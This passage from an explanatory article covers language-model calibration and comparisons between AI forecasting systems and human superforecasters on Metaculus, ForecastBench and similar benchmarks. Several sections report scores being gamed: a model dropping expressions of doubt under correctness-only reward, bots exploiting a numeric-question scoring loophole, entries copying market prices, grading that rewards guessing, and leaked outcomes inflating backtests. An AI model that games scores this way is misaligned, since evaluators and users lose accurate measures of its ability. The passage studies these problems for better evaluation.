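They also compared three versions of Mistral 7B. The base version and one trained further on example answers were better calibrated than a third, which had additional training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Training on examples uses the log score, a proper scoring rule, but the training on pairs does not. This fits the explanation that calibration worsens because of the training objective rather than post-training as such, though the comparison covers only three models.

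Calibration error can fall even when training makes a model stop expressing doubt. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. When they rewarded only correctness, accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0% and the ECE of stated confidence fell from 0.53 to 0.37. But a model that is right 63% of the time and always claims 100% confidence has an ECE and a Brier score of 0.37, exactly the figures they report. The model had apparently stopped expressing doubt, and its ECE fell only because it got more answers right. On six other datasets, where accuracy hardly changed, ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

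*Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar split for a newer model, Qwen3-4B. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered its ECE on competition mathematics from 0.169 to 0.132 but raised it on graduate-level science questions from 0.218 to 0.272, even though accuracy on those questions improved.

In the life-expectancy test by Michael and colleagues, reasoning models adjusted their confidence to the difficulty of the question much better than ordinary chat models did, so poor stated confidence may not be common to all post-trained models.

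### Does right-or-wrong grading reward guessing?

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* attributes hallucination partly to how people grade models. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks it examines give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 out of 100 questions and has a 10% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. It will score 60 with no mistakes if it abstains when unsure, but if it guesses, it will average a score of 64 with 36 mistakes. A developer who wants to rank higher on these benchmarks will therefore prefer a model that guesses.

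The proposed remedy is to choose a confidence threshold t, state it in the instructions and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A right answer earns 1 and abstaining earns 0. If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, the expected score for giving it is

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t, so answering raises the expected score only above the threshold. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. (The paper gives 2 points for 75%, but that is the penalty for a threshold of 67%.) With a threshold of 75%, the cautious model in the example still scores 60, and the guesser scores 64 − 3 × 36 = −44.

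Some exams for people, including earlier versions of the SAT, have used similar penalties. Unlike most earlier tests of language models, the paper's proposal announces the threshold and changes the main benchmarks rather than adding special tests for false statements. Testers could also run the same questions at several thresholds and check whether the model abstains more as the penalty rises, without asking it for a percentage.

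The argument is a better explanation of why models rarely abstain than of why they sound so sure. A model that answered every question and added "but I'm only 10% confident" would lose nothing under right-or-wrong grading. Human raters' preferences seem a more likely cause of unwarranted confidence. Benchmarks also affect models indirectly, since the effect depends on developers choosing training methods that raise benchmark scores. The paper doesn't include an experiment that changes the grading and measures the effect on the model.

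Announcing a penalty also doesn't correct a model's confidence. Suppose a model is 90% confident in answers that are right only 60% of the time. If the threshold for answering is 75%, it will still answer, and it will lose an average of 0.6 points per answer. It would have to learn from those losses in training before the rule could help.

The paper acknowledges that the right penalty depends on the harm an error would do, which varies between users, so any common threshold is somewhat arbitrary. Three grades also can't account for small errors or partial hedges. If another language model does the grading, it may mark a confident but wrong guess as correct.

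### Rewarding calibrated confidence

A single threshold tests only whether confidence is above or below one value. Averaging over all thresholds produces a score for the stated probability itself. Multiply the rule by 1 − t, so that a right answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one costs t, and suppose a model with confidence q answers whenever q is above t. Averaged over every t from 0 to 1, its score is q − q²/2 if it is right and −q²/2 if it is wrong. With y = 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, twice this score is

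reward = y − (q − y)²

Damani and colleagues also use this reward, but they derive it by subtracting a Brier score from the ordinary reward for correctness. If a model states confidence q in an answer that has probability p of being right, the expected reward is p² − (q − p)². The model therefore maximizes its expected reward by giving the answer with the highest p and stating q = p.

The reward needs the correctness term. With the Brier term alone, a model that gives an answer with a 60% chance of being correct and states 60% confidence has an expected reward of −0.24. It could do better by deliberately giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence, for a reward of 0. Adding the correctness term raises the honest answer's expected reward to 0.36 and leaves the deliberate error's at 0. Replacing the Brier term with the log score doesn't work, because the honest answer's expected reward would then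 be 0.60 − 0.67 = −0.07, which is still below 0.

Damani and colleagues trained a model on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. To vary the uncertainty, they removed none, one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer. The model had to reason, answer, analyse its uncertainty and then state its confidence. The table compares this training with training on the correctness reward alone, and with a separate classifier trained to predict whether the correctness-trained model was right.

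| Training | ECE, HotpotQA | AUROC, HotpotQA | ECE, six other datasets | AUROC, six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness, plus separate classifier | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Correctness and Brier reward | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

Adding the Brier term barely lowered accuracy on HotpotQA, from 63.0% to 62.1%. It also improved discrimination, which recalibration can't do, because the model can learn to connect its confidence with features of each question. Changing the prompt had much less effect than changing the reward. Asking the correctness-trained model to analyse its uncertainty lowered its ECE only to 0.34.

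The new reward still gave the best results outside HotpotQA, but its ECE there was 0.21, which is large. Part of its success on HotpotQA may come from the missing paragraphs, which are a clear sign of uncertainty that most other questions lack. After training on mathematics, ECE was also lower on mathematics (0.10) than elsewhere (0.25). Starting the mathematics training with 500 worked examples of uncertainty analysis reduced these to 0.08 and 0.18, but accuracy elsewhere fell to 43.8%, below the untrained model's 47.8%. In *RL-ARC* (2026), which uses another method to train for calibration, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model also lost accuracy outside its training domain, but less than with other training methods.

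### Training on settled forecasting questions

When a model forecasts events, the Brier score can serve as the whole reward, because the model can't swap the event for an easier one. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model this way on yes-or-no questions, 10,000 from the prediction market Polymarket and about 100,000 generated by computer. Each prompt included news headlines from before the forecast date. The researchers trained the model on each question once, in chronological order, then tested it on 1,265 questions with forecast dates after the last training question had settled.

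A common training algorithm, GRPO, made a model extremely overconfident even though the reward, the Brier score, is proper. GRPO compares several forecasts for the same question and divides the differences in reward by their standard deviation. Suppose it compares forecasts of 90% and 100%. The 100% forecast scores better by 0.01 if the event happens, and the 90% forecast scores better by 0.19 if it doesn't. After the division, both differences are the same size, so training favours 100% for any event that happens more than half the time. Without the division, training would favour 100% only for events that happen more than 95% of the time.

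In an early experiment with standard GRPO, 39.3% of the forecasts were below 10% or above 90%. Removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation reduced this to 7.9%, but the model then sometimes produced gibberish or switched between English and Chinese. The researchers added penalties for this before training on the full set. They also tried ReMax, which doesn't use this division either, and combined seven of its forecasts for each question.

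| Forecaster | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Model before this training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| Trained with ReMax, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Trained with modified GRPO | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Training improved both the Brier score and ECE. The small model ended up with a better Brier score than o1, but a much worse one than the market. The differences in ECE between the last versions and the market are hard to interpret because, with ten groups of about 126 questions each, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have an ECE of around 0.03.

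Turtel and colleagues tested only on Polymarket questions, so their results don't show whether the better calibration carries over to other kinds of forecasts. *FutureWorld* (2026) points out that Turtel and colleagues' model never learned to look for information, because it worked from headlines the researchers had collected. *FutureWorld* instead trains agents that search for evidence on open questions, and rewards them when the questions settle.

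### Calibration as a training target

A low calibration error on new questions is evidence that a model is calibrated on questions of that kind, even if the developer trained for it. It is weaker evidence of anything more, such as an ability to tell which of its answers are right. On HotpotQA, a model that was right 62.1% of the time and always stated 62.1% would have an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.235. The model that Damani and colleagues trained had an ECE of 0.03 and a Brier score of 0.21, which is only about a tenth better. The fall in ECE from 0.37 to 0.03 therefore makes the improvement in telling right answers from wrong ones look much larger than it was.

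A trained model's explanations are worth checking separately from its forecasts. Training rewards each forecast according to the single outcome that occurred. Xu et al. (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, warn that this can favour reasoning that justifies the known outcome over reasoning that the evidence supported at the time. They describe this as a possible problem and don't measure how often it occurs.

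Tests that the reward didn't cover are more informative than the kind of score the model was trained on. Damani and colleagues added up the average confidence their model gave to each of several answers to the same question, only one of which could be right. The totals were close to 100% on HotpotQA but often above 100% on other datasets, so at least some of those confidences were too high.

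## Scoring AI forecasts against real events

According to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), the ideal way to test a forecasting system is to ask it about future events and score its answers as the outcomes become known. Several organisations now run such tests regularly, despite having to wait for the outcomes.

### One question from start to finish

In early 2026 Metaculus ran a tournament for bots, which are programs that forecast automatically, usually with one or more language models. One question was whether Anthropic would be a designated supply chain risk on 1 May 2026.

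The writer of a question like this has to specify whose designation counts and which source will decide it, so Metaculus attaches background, settlement criteria and fine print. It still had to annul 30 of the tournament's 327 questions. The deadline also has to be exact. Another question was whether OpenAI would file its first papers for a stock-market listing before 15 March 2026, so a filing on 16 March would have counted as a no.

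The next step is to record the forecasts before anyone knows the answer. Metaculus opened a new question every two hours and closed it after an hour and a half, so only an automatic system could answer them all. Ten professional forecasters also forecast on about a third of the questions. They had three days for each one, and the bots forecast during the last hour and a half. Neither side could see the other's forecasts.

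The Anthropic question settled as yes. To compare two forecasters, Metaculus takes the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities they gave to what happened:

head-to-head score = 100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

Suppose the bots said 80% and the professionals said 70%. The bots would score 100 × ln(0.8/0.7), or about 13 points, if the answer was yes, and 100 × ln(0.2/0.3), or about −41, if it was no. This score is based on the difference between the two groups' log scores, so it rewards honest forecasts just as a log score does.

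Questions with numeric answers are harder to score fairly. A forecaster spreads probability over a range, and the score depends on the probability density at the true value. Some bot makers noticed that certain quantities, such as monthly aircraft deliveries, must be whole numbers. Their bots put all the probability into narrow spikes at those values, which raised their scores without making the forecasts any better. Human forecasters had to draw their forecasts on a screen and couldn't easily do the same. When Metaculus found such questions, it converted them to a format without this loophole.

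### Comparing forecasters who answered different questions

Metaculus can compare bots and professionals directly because both answered the same questions. ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, can't do this because its human scores come from July 2024 and the AI systems tested since then have answered later questions.

ForecastBench (2025) opens a new round of 500 questions every two weeks. Half are dataset questions, which a computer generates from templates and public data such as share prices, economic statistics and records of armed conflict. The other half are market questions, taken from forecasting platforms such as Metaculus and Polymarket. The original design scored market questions that were still open against the crowd's current forecast, so those provisional scores measured agreement with the crowd.

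Brier scores from different sets of questions aren't comparable unless they are adjusted for difficulty. Suppose one forecaster scores 0.05 on easy questions where market prices score 0.04, and another scores 0.15 on hard questions where they score 0.17. Subtracting the market's score gives 0.01 for the first forecaster and −0.02 for the second, which puts the second ahead because lower scores are better.

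ForecastBench's main leaderboard makes this adjustment on market questions. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), published under a pseudonym, recalculates the human result from the benchmark's public code and data. Thirty-nine superforecasters, people selected for their unusually accurate past forecasts, answered the July 2024 questions. On the 57 market questions that had settled by August 2026, their median forecast had a Brier score of 0.0830 and the market price had 0.1003, so their adjusted score is −0.0173.

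Dataset questions have no market price, so the institute estimates their difficulty from the scores of everyone who answered them. Suppose superforecasters scored 0.08 on an old set of questions and a model scored 0.12. On a newer set, the same model scored 0.18 and a new AI system scored 0.14. The superforecasters and the new system each beat the model by 0.04, so they are rated equal even though they never answered the same question. The actual calculation combines many such comparisons.

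This kind of link works only if the model that answers both sets of questions is equally good on both. A model's knowledge goes out of date, so it may do worse on the newer questions, which would make them look harder and the new system look better than it is. The institute therefore leaves a model out of the difficulty estimate once more than a year has passed since the end of its training data.

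In the institute's simulations, as Dominus reports them, rankings by adjusted score had a correlation of 0.91 with the true rankings, compared with 0.64 for rankings by raw Brier score. But subtracting the market's score is fair only if a forecaster's advantage over the market doesn't depend on the kind of question. Dominus found that it does, because forecasters do best relative to the market when its price is near 50%. Correcting for the superforecasters' mix of questions changed their score very little, though, from −0.0173 to −0.0179.

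### The Brier Index

ForecastBench publishes its results on a scale that runs the opposite way from the Brier score:

Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100

On this index, a perfect forecaster gets 100, someone who always says 50% gets 50, and someone who is always certain and always wrong gets 0. A Brier score of 0.103 becomes 67.9. In *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds interpret this as the score of a forecaster who gives 67.9% to everything that happens and 32.1% to everything that doesn't. The index is not a percentage of correct answers. A forecaster who gave 51% to every event that happened and 49% to every event that didn't would be on the right side of 50% every time and have an index of 51.

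The post introducing the index claimed it was strictly proper, like the Brier score. A reader pointed out that for a single question the index is 100 minus the absolute error in percentage points, and absolute error rewards exaggerating confidence. The Forecasting Research Institute accepted the correction. The rankings don't change, because a lower average Brier score always gives a higher index. Over hundreds of questions, forecasters also gain little by exaggerating.

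Index values published on different dates aren't comparable, so a lower value doesn't necessarily mean the forecasts got worse. An adjusted score can be negative, so before taking the square root, ForecastBench adds a constant equal to the market's average Brier score over all settled market questions. In August 2026 that constant was 0.0769, which raised the superforecasters' adjusted score from −0.0173 to 0.0596 and gave them an index of 75.6. In April their index was 80.3. Their forecasts hadn't changed, but the constant had risen by 37% as harder questions settled.

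### ForecastBench's claim of parity

Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025) reports that in October 2025 the best language model on the leaderboard was still OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released that February, and that it trailed the superforecasters. By spring 2026, the leading AI entries still trailed, with an adjusted Brier score of 0.103 against the superforecasters' 0.086. One of the two leaders was a preview of xAI's Grok 4.20 from October 2025. Kučinskas and colleagues extrapolated the progress so far linearly and projected parity in May 2027, with a 95% interval from April 2026 to May 2028.

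AI systems likely matched superforecasters sooner than the central estimate had predicted. Scott Alexander's blog post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, published on 2 July 2026, described startups that claimed large profits from AI forecasts. Two weeks later, the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, which tested whether each leading system was as accurate as the superforecasters.

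| Developer of the system (leaderboard of July 2026) | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|
| Cassi AI | 0.41 |
| xAI, two entries | 0.16 and 0.15 |
| Google DeepMind | 0.14 |

A p-value of 0.14 means that two equally accurate forecasters would show a gap at least this large, in the same direction, 14% of the time. By convention, researchers call a gap significant only when this figure is below 5%, so none of these systems was distinguishable from the superforecasters.

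AI systems had matched the superforecasters on dataset questions by May 2026, and by July, seventeen entries ranked above them on a preliminary leaderboard that covers only those questions. This is less surprising than the result on market questions, because looking up long data series and working out base rates suits a computer. Cassi AI's entry of 10 May 2026 was the first named system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions, which are more often about one-off events. Cassi's program breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and has another model weigh their reasoning.

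Cassi's lead on market questions is small, and the superforecasters' score is too uncertain to confirm it. Dominus calculated adjusted scores of −0.0220 for Cassi and −0.0173 for the superforecasters. The superforecasters' score rests on 57 questions, so its 95% interval is wide, from −0.0354 to −0.0016. Testing Cassi on thousands more questions would not narrow that interval. Those 57 questions also count for half of the superforecasters' overall score, the same weight as their 521 settled dataset questions.

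The institute gave most of these warnings itself. It said that its comparison with 2024 grows less reliable over time, and that the results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead. It also announced a new round of superforecaster predictions for autumn 2026, but no results seem to be public yet.

### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by superforecasters, replied within days in *Not So Fast*. The company has a commercial interest in the answer, but its factual points can be checked. Its main objection is that the human forecasts in the comparison stopped in July 2024. The superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss questions in teams and revise their answers as news arrives. The company cites randomised trials in which teams did better than individuals.

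ForecastBench's comparison of AI systems with superforecasters still stands, but it applies only to superforecasters working alone under one set of conditions. A team that could argue and update its forecasts would probably have scored better. Working alone was less of a disadvantage than it might seem, though, because the human score comes from the median of 39 forecasts, and taking a median already cancels many individual errors.

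Good Judgment also doubts that market questions test judgment. It cites the questions of whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo and whether July 2026 would be the warmest on record. Both have plenty of historical data behind them, so they are effectively dataset questions. Good Judgment adds that some systems may also be repeating the market prices they see.

Several superforecasters had raised doubts about the benchmark before AI took the lead. In a survey the institute published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the ForecastBench mark by 2028, earlier than the median expert (2030) or member of the public (2033). Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes some of their reasons. One was that new AI entries arrive every two weeks, so one of them will eventually pass the mark by luck. This is a fair concern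 about any single top-ranked system, but it applies less when a group of systems get close to the mark together.

In July the company supported its case partly by citing Metaculus's finding that professionals had always led the bots by a large margin. Less than six weeks later, Metaculus published a new comparison in which most of that margin was gone.

### Metaculus's professionals and bots

*Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reports on the Spring 2026 tournament, which had 173 bots and 297 scored questions. Ten professionals answered 99 of these questions. Metaculus combined the professionals into one team and the ten best bots into another, taking each team's median forecast on yes-or-no questions. It chose the bots by their scores on questions the professionals hadn't answered, because choosing them on the shared questions would have favoured bots that got lucky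 there.

| Season | Bot team's average score against professionals | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |

If the professionals gave the right answer to a yes-or-no question a 70% probability, a score of −20 means the bots gave it about 57%, and a score of −1.25 means they gave it about 69%. The one-sided p-value for the spring gap was 0.247.

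This design has two advantages over ForecastBench's. Both sides answered the same questions at the same time, so no difficulty adjustment is needed, and the professionals could discuss the questions with each other. Its main weakness is its small sample of 99 shared questions a season. It also covers only events that settle within a few months.

The professionals outscored the bots on 64% of the shared questions in the spring. If each side had been equally likely to win each question, a split that uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. When the bots won, they won by larger margins, which nearly closed the gap in average scores. Individually, nine of the ten professionals beat every bot, which suggests that combining forecasts helped the bots more than the professionals.

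The gap was even smaller in the summer season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the bot team scored −0.26 against the professionals, with a two-sided p-value of 0.935. Only four professionals now beat every bot. Adding weaker bots lowered the team's score, and a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

The software around a model matters more than it used to. Metaculus also enters its own bots, which all use the same short prompt with different language models. In the second quarter of 2025, the best of these used OpenAI's o3 (April 2025) and came second out of 96. In the spring of 2026, the best used GPT-5.1 (November 2025) and came only 18th out of 173. In all eight pairs of bots that differed in how much the model reasoned before answering, the bot that reasoned more scored higher. Results for "AI forecasters" may therefore be weak evidence of what a chatbot will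 produce when a user simply asks it for a probability.

### Why "no significant difference" doesn't mean equal

A test can fail to find a difference between two forecasters because there isn't one, or because the test has too few questions to detect it. If they answer only five questions, the gap between them will almost never be statistically significant, even if one is far better. For this reason, Metaculus warns against reading its spring result as a tie.

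The spring interval implies a standard error of about 1.8 points. If the professionals' true average lead were 4.5 points, a one-sided test at the 5% level would fail to detect it about one time in five.

To show that two forecasters are nearly equal, a tester has to choose in advance the largest difference that would not matter, then show that the whole interval for the difference falls within that margin. Suppose the margin is 5 points, roughly the difference between assigning the right answer a probability of 70% and assigning it 67%. The spring result would pass, because its interval runs from −4.87 to 2.37.

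The summer result would fail, even though its average is closer to zero and its p-value is higher. A gap of 0.26 with a p-value of 0.935 implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, which gives an interval from roughly −6.5 to 6. The summer data are compatible with a larger human lead than the spring data are. A high p-value is poor evidence of equality because it can come from noisy data as easily as from a small gap.

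The same applies to ForecastBench. Its p-values show that the data are consistent with equal accuracy, but not how large a difference the data rule out. The word "parity" may lead readers to assume that even small differences are ruled out. The evidence for improvement over time is much stronger. The Metaculus bots' 2025 intervals lie entirely below −7, and their spring 2026 interval lies entirely above −5.

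### The Metaculus Cup

On 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. The Hindustan Times reports that hundreds of entrants forecast outcomes such as the price of Brent crude and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak. Jeffrey Liang, a Texan who developed the winning bot, said he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. His bot beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

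The cup is weaker evidence about the best human forecasters than the professional tournament is. Anyone can enter, so the entrants aren't necessarily the best available, and the order of a few leaders in one season depends a lot on luck. The scoring also rewards entrants for being close to the truth for as long as possible. A bot can check the news on every question every day, which few people would do for a share of a $5,000 prize, so its advantage is real in practice but comes partly from effort.

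Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) cautions that such results are like exhibition matches. Its author works with Preseen, whose bot came third in the spring cup, so this caution goes against his own interest. He still thinks AI forecasters are now close to human performance, though he argued the opposite a year earlier. The cup's questions settle within four months, and Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* lists long-range and conditional forecasting among the abilities AI systems have yet to prove.

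### Better calibrated but no more accurate

The Brier Index and the head-to-head score both combine calibration with discrimination, so none of these contests measures calibration by itself. A bot could catch up with the professionals by improving either its calibration or its discrimination.

Prophet Arena, a live benchmark launched in 2025 with questions from prediction markets, reported calibration and Brier scores separately. The language models it tested, all available by 2025, were better calibrated than the market prices but had similar Brier scores on the same questions. The market prices must therefore have been better at discrimination, which is separating events that will happen from those that won't, so recalibration could improve them more than it could improve the models' forecasts.

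The small model that Turtel and colleagues trained on Polymarket questions had an expected calibration error (ECE) close to the market's but a much worse Brier score, so its main weakness was also discrimination, the ability to separate events that happen from those that don't.

KalshiBench, published in December 2025, found large differences in calibration between models that picked the right side about equally often. It tested five models on 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi, with outcomes that came after the models' training data ended. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, had an ECE of 0.120, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025 and set to reason at length, had 0.395. GPT-5.2's probabilities were more than three times as far from the observed frequencies, although the two models had similar accuracy. All five models were overconfident, and only one had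 a better Brier score than it would have had by always giving the base rate.

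## When a good forecasting score does not measure foresight

Outcomes take months to arrive, so researchers often test AI forecasters on events that have already happened. In a backtest, they give a system a past date, ask it to forecast from what people knew at the time, and score its answers. But the system may have information from after that date, a problem called temporal leakage. Live contests avoid this problem, but a forecaster can still do well in them by copying a market price or by betting on one event that decides many questions.

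### Questions that give away the answer

Suppose a tester in 2025 asks a system to forecast, as if it were 2021, whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a system that can identify the current year can rule out a yes, because nobody could have confirmed it yet. This example comes from *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, by Paleka and colleagues. The reverse is true of a question such as whether Sudan will have a civil war before 2036. A no can't be confirmed until 2036, so if the answer is already known, it must be yes. Paleka and colleagues found that the answers to at least 3.8% of the questions in one data set, and at least 10% in another, could be deduced in this way. Testers can prevent this by keeping only questions for which either answer could have been confirmed by the day of the test.

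Questions written afterwards from news reports also leak their answers, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. One data set included a question about whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of Omira Street in Detroit in early November 2024, which hardly anyone would have asked in advance. To measure such clues, Paleka and colleagues trained a small language model from 2021 on earlier questions from this data set and tested it on later ones, without giving it any news. It picked the right answer out of four up to 80% of the time, where chance is 25%. On yes-or-no questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold, it was right only 55% and 59% of the time, where chance is 50%. Questions that people wrote before the event are therefore much safer for measuring foresight.

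### Search results from the future

Many forecasting systems search the web, so a backtest has to hide pages published after the forecast date. Search engines have date filters, but websites often update a page without changing its date. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, a Japanese organisation of atomic-bomb survivors, and limited the results to January to September 2024. One result, dated 14 January, mentioned the group's Nobel Peace Prize, which was not announced until October.

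Even unchanged old pages can leak information, because today's search engine ranks them. A search for "wuhan" limited to dates before December 2018 gave prominent results about the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became widely known only during the COVID-19 pandemic.

Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026) measured how much leaked information affects forecasts in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*. They split each model's written reasoning into single claims, looked up when each claim first became public, and weighted it by how much it moved the forecast. They used 827 questions that resolved after the training cutoffs of all three models tested. When the models used a date-filtered search, claims from after the forecast date made up 16.7% to 18.5% of the weight. Without search, their share was at most 0.6%, so nearly all of the leakage came from the search results.

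Their remedy is to check every claim, search again for older evidence if any claim fails, and base the final forecast only on claims that pass. This cut the share to between 2.7% and 4.2%. On 1,942 older questions, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B had a Brier score of 0.195 without search, 0.146 with search, and 0.161 with search and checking. Checking therefore removed about 30% of the apparent benefit of search, though it may also have removed some legitimate evidence. The method can find only leaks that appear in the written reasoning, and a model's forecast may depend on information missing from that reasoning.

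### Outcomes in the training data

Even with search turned off, a model can draw on outcomes that were in its training data. Developers usually publish a cutoff date for that data, but they intend it as a guide for users and don't guarantee that it is exact enough for testing. OpenAI's GPT-4o had a stated cutoff of October 2023, and it first answered Paleka and colleagues that it had no information about a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When they told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. This may have been a guess, because newspapers were already discussing a November visit in October. Phan and colleagues used GPT-4o in the system they compared with the human crowd on 177 settled questions, so doubts about the model's cutoff apply to that result too.

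Testers can allow a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff, or use only questions that settled after the model's release. Both methods reduce the number of usable questions, and that number is shrinking because developers now release models sooner after the cutoff and replace them faster.

A common check for leakage is to compare scores on events before and after the cutoff. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) makes this comparison using 3,000 settled Polymarket questions. The models saw only the question, without search results or a market price. The table gives Brier scores for the four Claude models.

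| Model | Training cutoff | Settled by the end of 2024 | Settled from 30 June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | March 2025 | 0.211 | 0.183 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | July 2025 | 0.196 | 0.186 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | August 2025 | 0.211 | 0.192 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | January 2026 | 0.220 | 0.189 |

The models scored slightly worse on the older questions, but would have scored far better on them if they had remembered most of the outcomes. This comparison is flawed because Li and colleagues treat every question in the last column as later than the models' training data, which by their own list of cutoffs is true only for Claude Opus 4.1. That model had the best score in the column, 0.033 better than always forecasting the base rate, so leakage probably doesn't explain why the Claude models beat the base rate.

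Even with a correct dividing line, this check can't measure leakage. A model legitimately knows more about the period around its cutoff than about later months, so its forecasts get worse for later questions even if it remembers no outcomes. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) scored five leading models only on questions that settled at least 30 days after each model's cutoff. Four still did significantly better on the earlier questions, by up to 0.061 on the Brier score after subtracting the crowd's score. That largest gap is more than three times the superforecasters' lead over the market price on ForecastBench, and a tester could easily have mistaken it for leakage.

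Equal scores before and after the cutoff don't prove that a backtest is free of leakage, either. The older questions may have been harder, and leakage may have made up the difference. Zhang and Stadie prove that forecasts and outcomes alone are consistent with leakage accounting for any share of the model's advantage over the worst possible score, from none to all of it.

### How much leakage is worth

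A faint memory of the outcome can improve a score a lot. Suppose a model's honest forecast is h, the outcome is y (1 or 0), and the memory moves the forecast a fraction w of the way from h to y. The error shrinks from h − y to (1 − w)(h − y), so the Brier score improves by

(h − y)² · w(2 − w)

Suppose an event happened, and a model with no memory of the outcome would have given it a 40% chance. That forecast has a Brier score of 0.36, where lower is better. If partial memory of the outcome moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, the score falls to 0.09. This is 75% of the improvement that perfect memory would give. If the original forecast were 90%, moving halfway to the truth would improve the score by less than 0.01. Leakage therefore matters most on surprising outcomes, which best separate good forecasters from average ones.

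Zhang and Stadie tested the formula by deliberately leaking outcomes into a language model's training data. They trained two copies of the model on the same news-style documents, but removed the outcomes from one copy's documents. One document stating the outcome improved the Brier score on that question by about 0.01, 16 documents by about 0.04, and 64 by 0.063. The formula fitted most of the results but overestimated the improvement on the hardest questions.

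Measuring leakage in a released model requires comparison forecasts that are free of it. For GPT-5.5, Zhang and Stadie used live forecasts that ForecastBench had archived from related OpenAI models. GPT-5.5's advantage over these forecasts fell abruptly by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff, which suggests that it had memorized earlier outcomes. The true benefit from leakage per question may be smaller, because the same kind of estimate gave 0.052 in the experiment with planted leaks, where the real benefit averaged 0.024.

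A different comparison, with GPT-5 as the control, found no significant leakage in any of five models, but it could reliably detect only effects above roughly 0.05 to 0.10. When the control is a good enough match, the tester can correct the score by adding the estimated benefit from leakage, so a backtest score of 0.12 with an estimated benefit of 0.03 becomes 0.15.

### Copying the market price

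For each market question, ForecastBench gives entrants the market price from ten days before the forecast is due. Entrants can get a respectable score by submitting that price unchanged. Dominus, writing pseudonymously in August 2026, calculated that this would earn 70.93 on the Brier Index, where higher is better. The superforecasters scored 75.6, and Cassi AI's leading system scored about a point more than they did.

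The Forecasting Research Institute didn't explain in its parity announcement how it scores market questions, so Dominus took the rule from the benchmark's public code. The market price on the due date has an average Brier score of 0.0769. The older price that entrants see is about 0.0076 worse, for a total of 0.0845. The institute's index formula converts that to (1 − √0.0845) × 100, or 70.9.

Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 scored no better than an entry that copied the market price would have. Dominus also compared 527 sets of forecasts with the market, and 442 were worse by a statistically significant margin. The article describes these as worse than the price the entrants "were handed", but the test used the due-date price, which was ten days newer and more accurate. Some of the 442 may therefore have matched or beaten the price the entrants saw.

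With 527 tests, a few entries will appear to beat the market by luck. Dominus used a correction that limits the expected share of false discoveries to 5%, and with it no entry beat the market. Without the correction, Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017) both did. Dominus argues that these two don't need the correction because other people had singled them out beforehand. That argument is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the human reference from the start, but weaker for Cassi, whose system the institute singled out for ranking high on the same leaderboard.

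Giving the benchmark's own baseline models the price raised their median index from 51.5 to 68.1. The first score is barely better than forecasting 50% every time, and the second is still below what the models would have got by copying the price exactly.

Copying market prices is hard to prove from the forecasts alone. According to Good Judgment, forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. But half of the market questions have a price within 5 percentage points of 0% or 100%, so even an independent forecaster would agree closely with the market on many of them. The superforecasters also saw the prices, and some mentioned them in their explanations.

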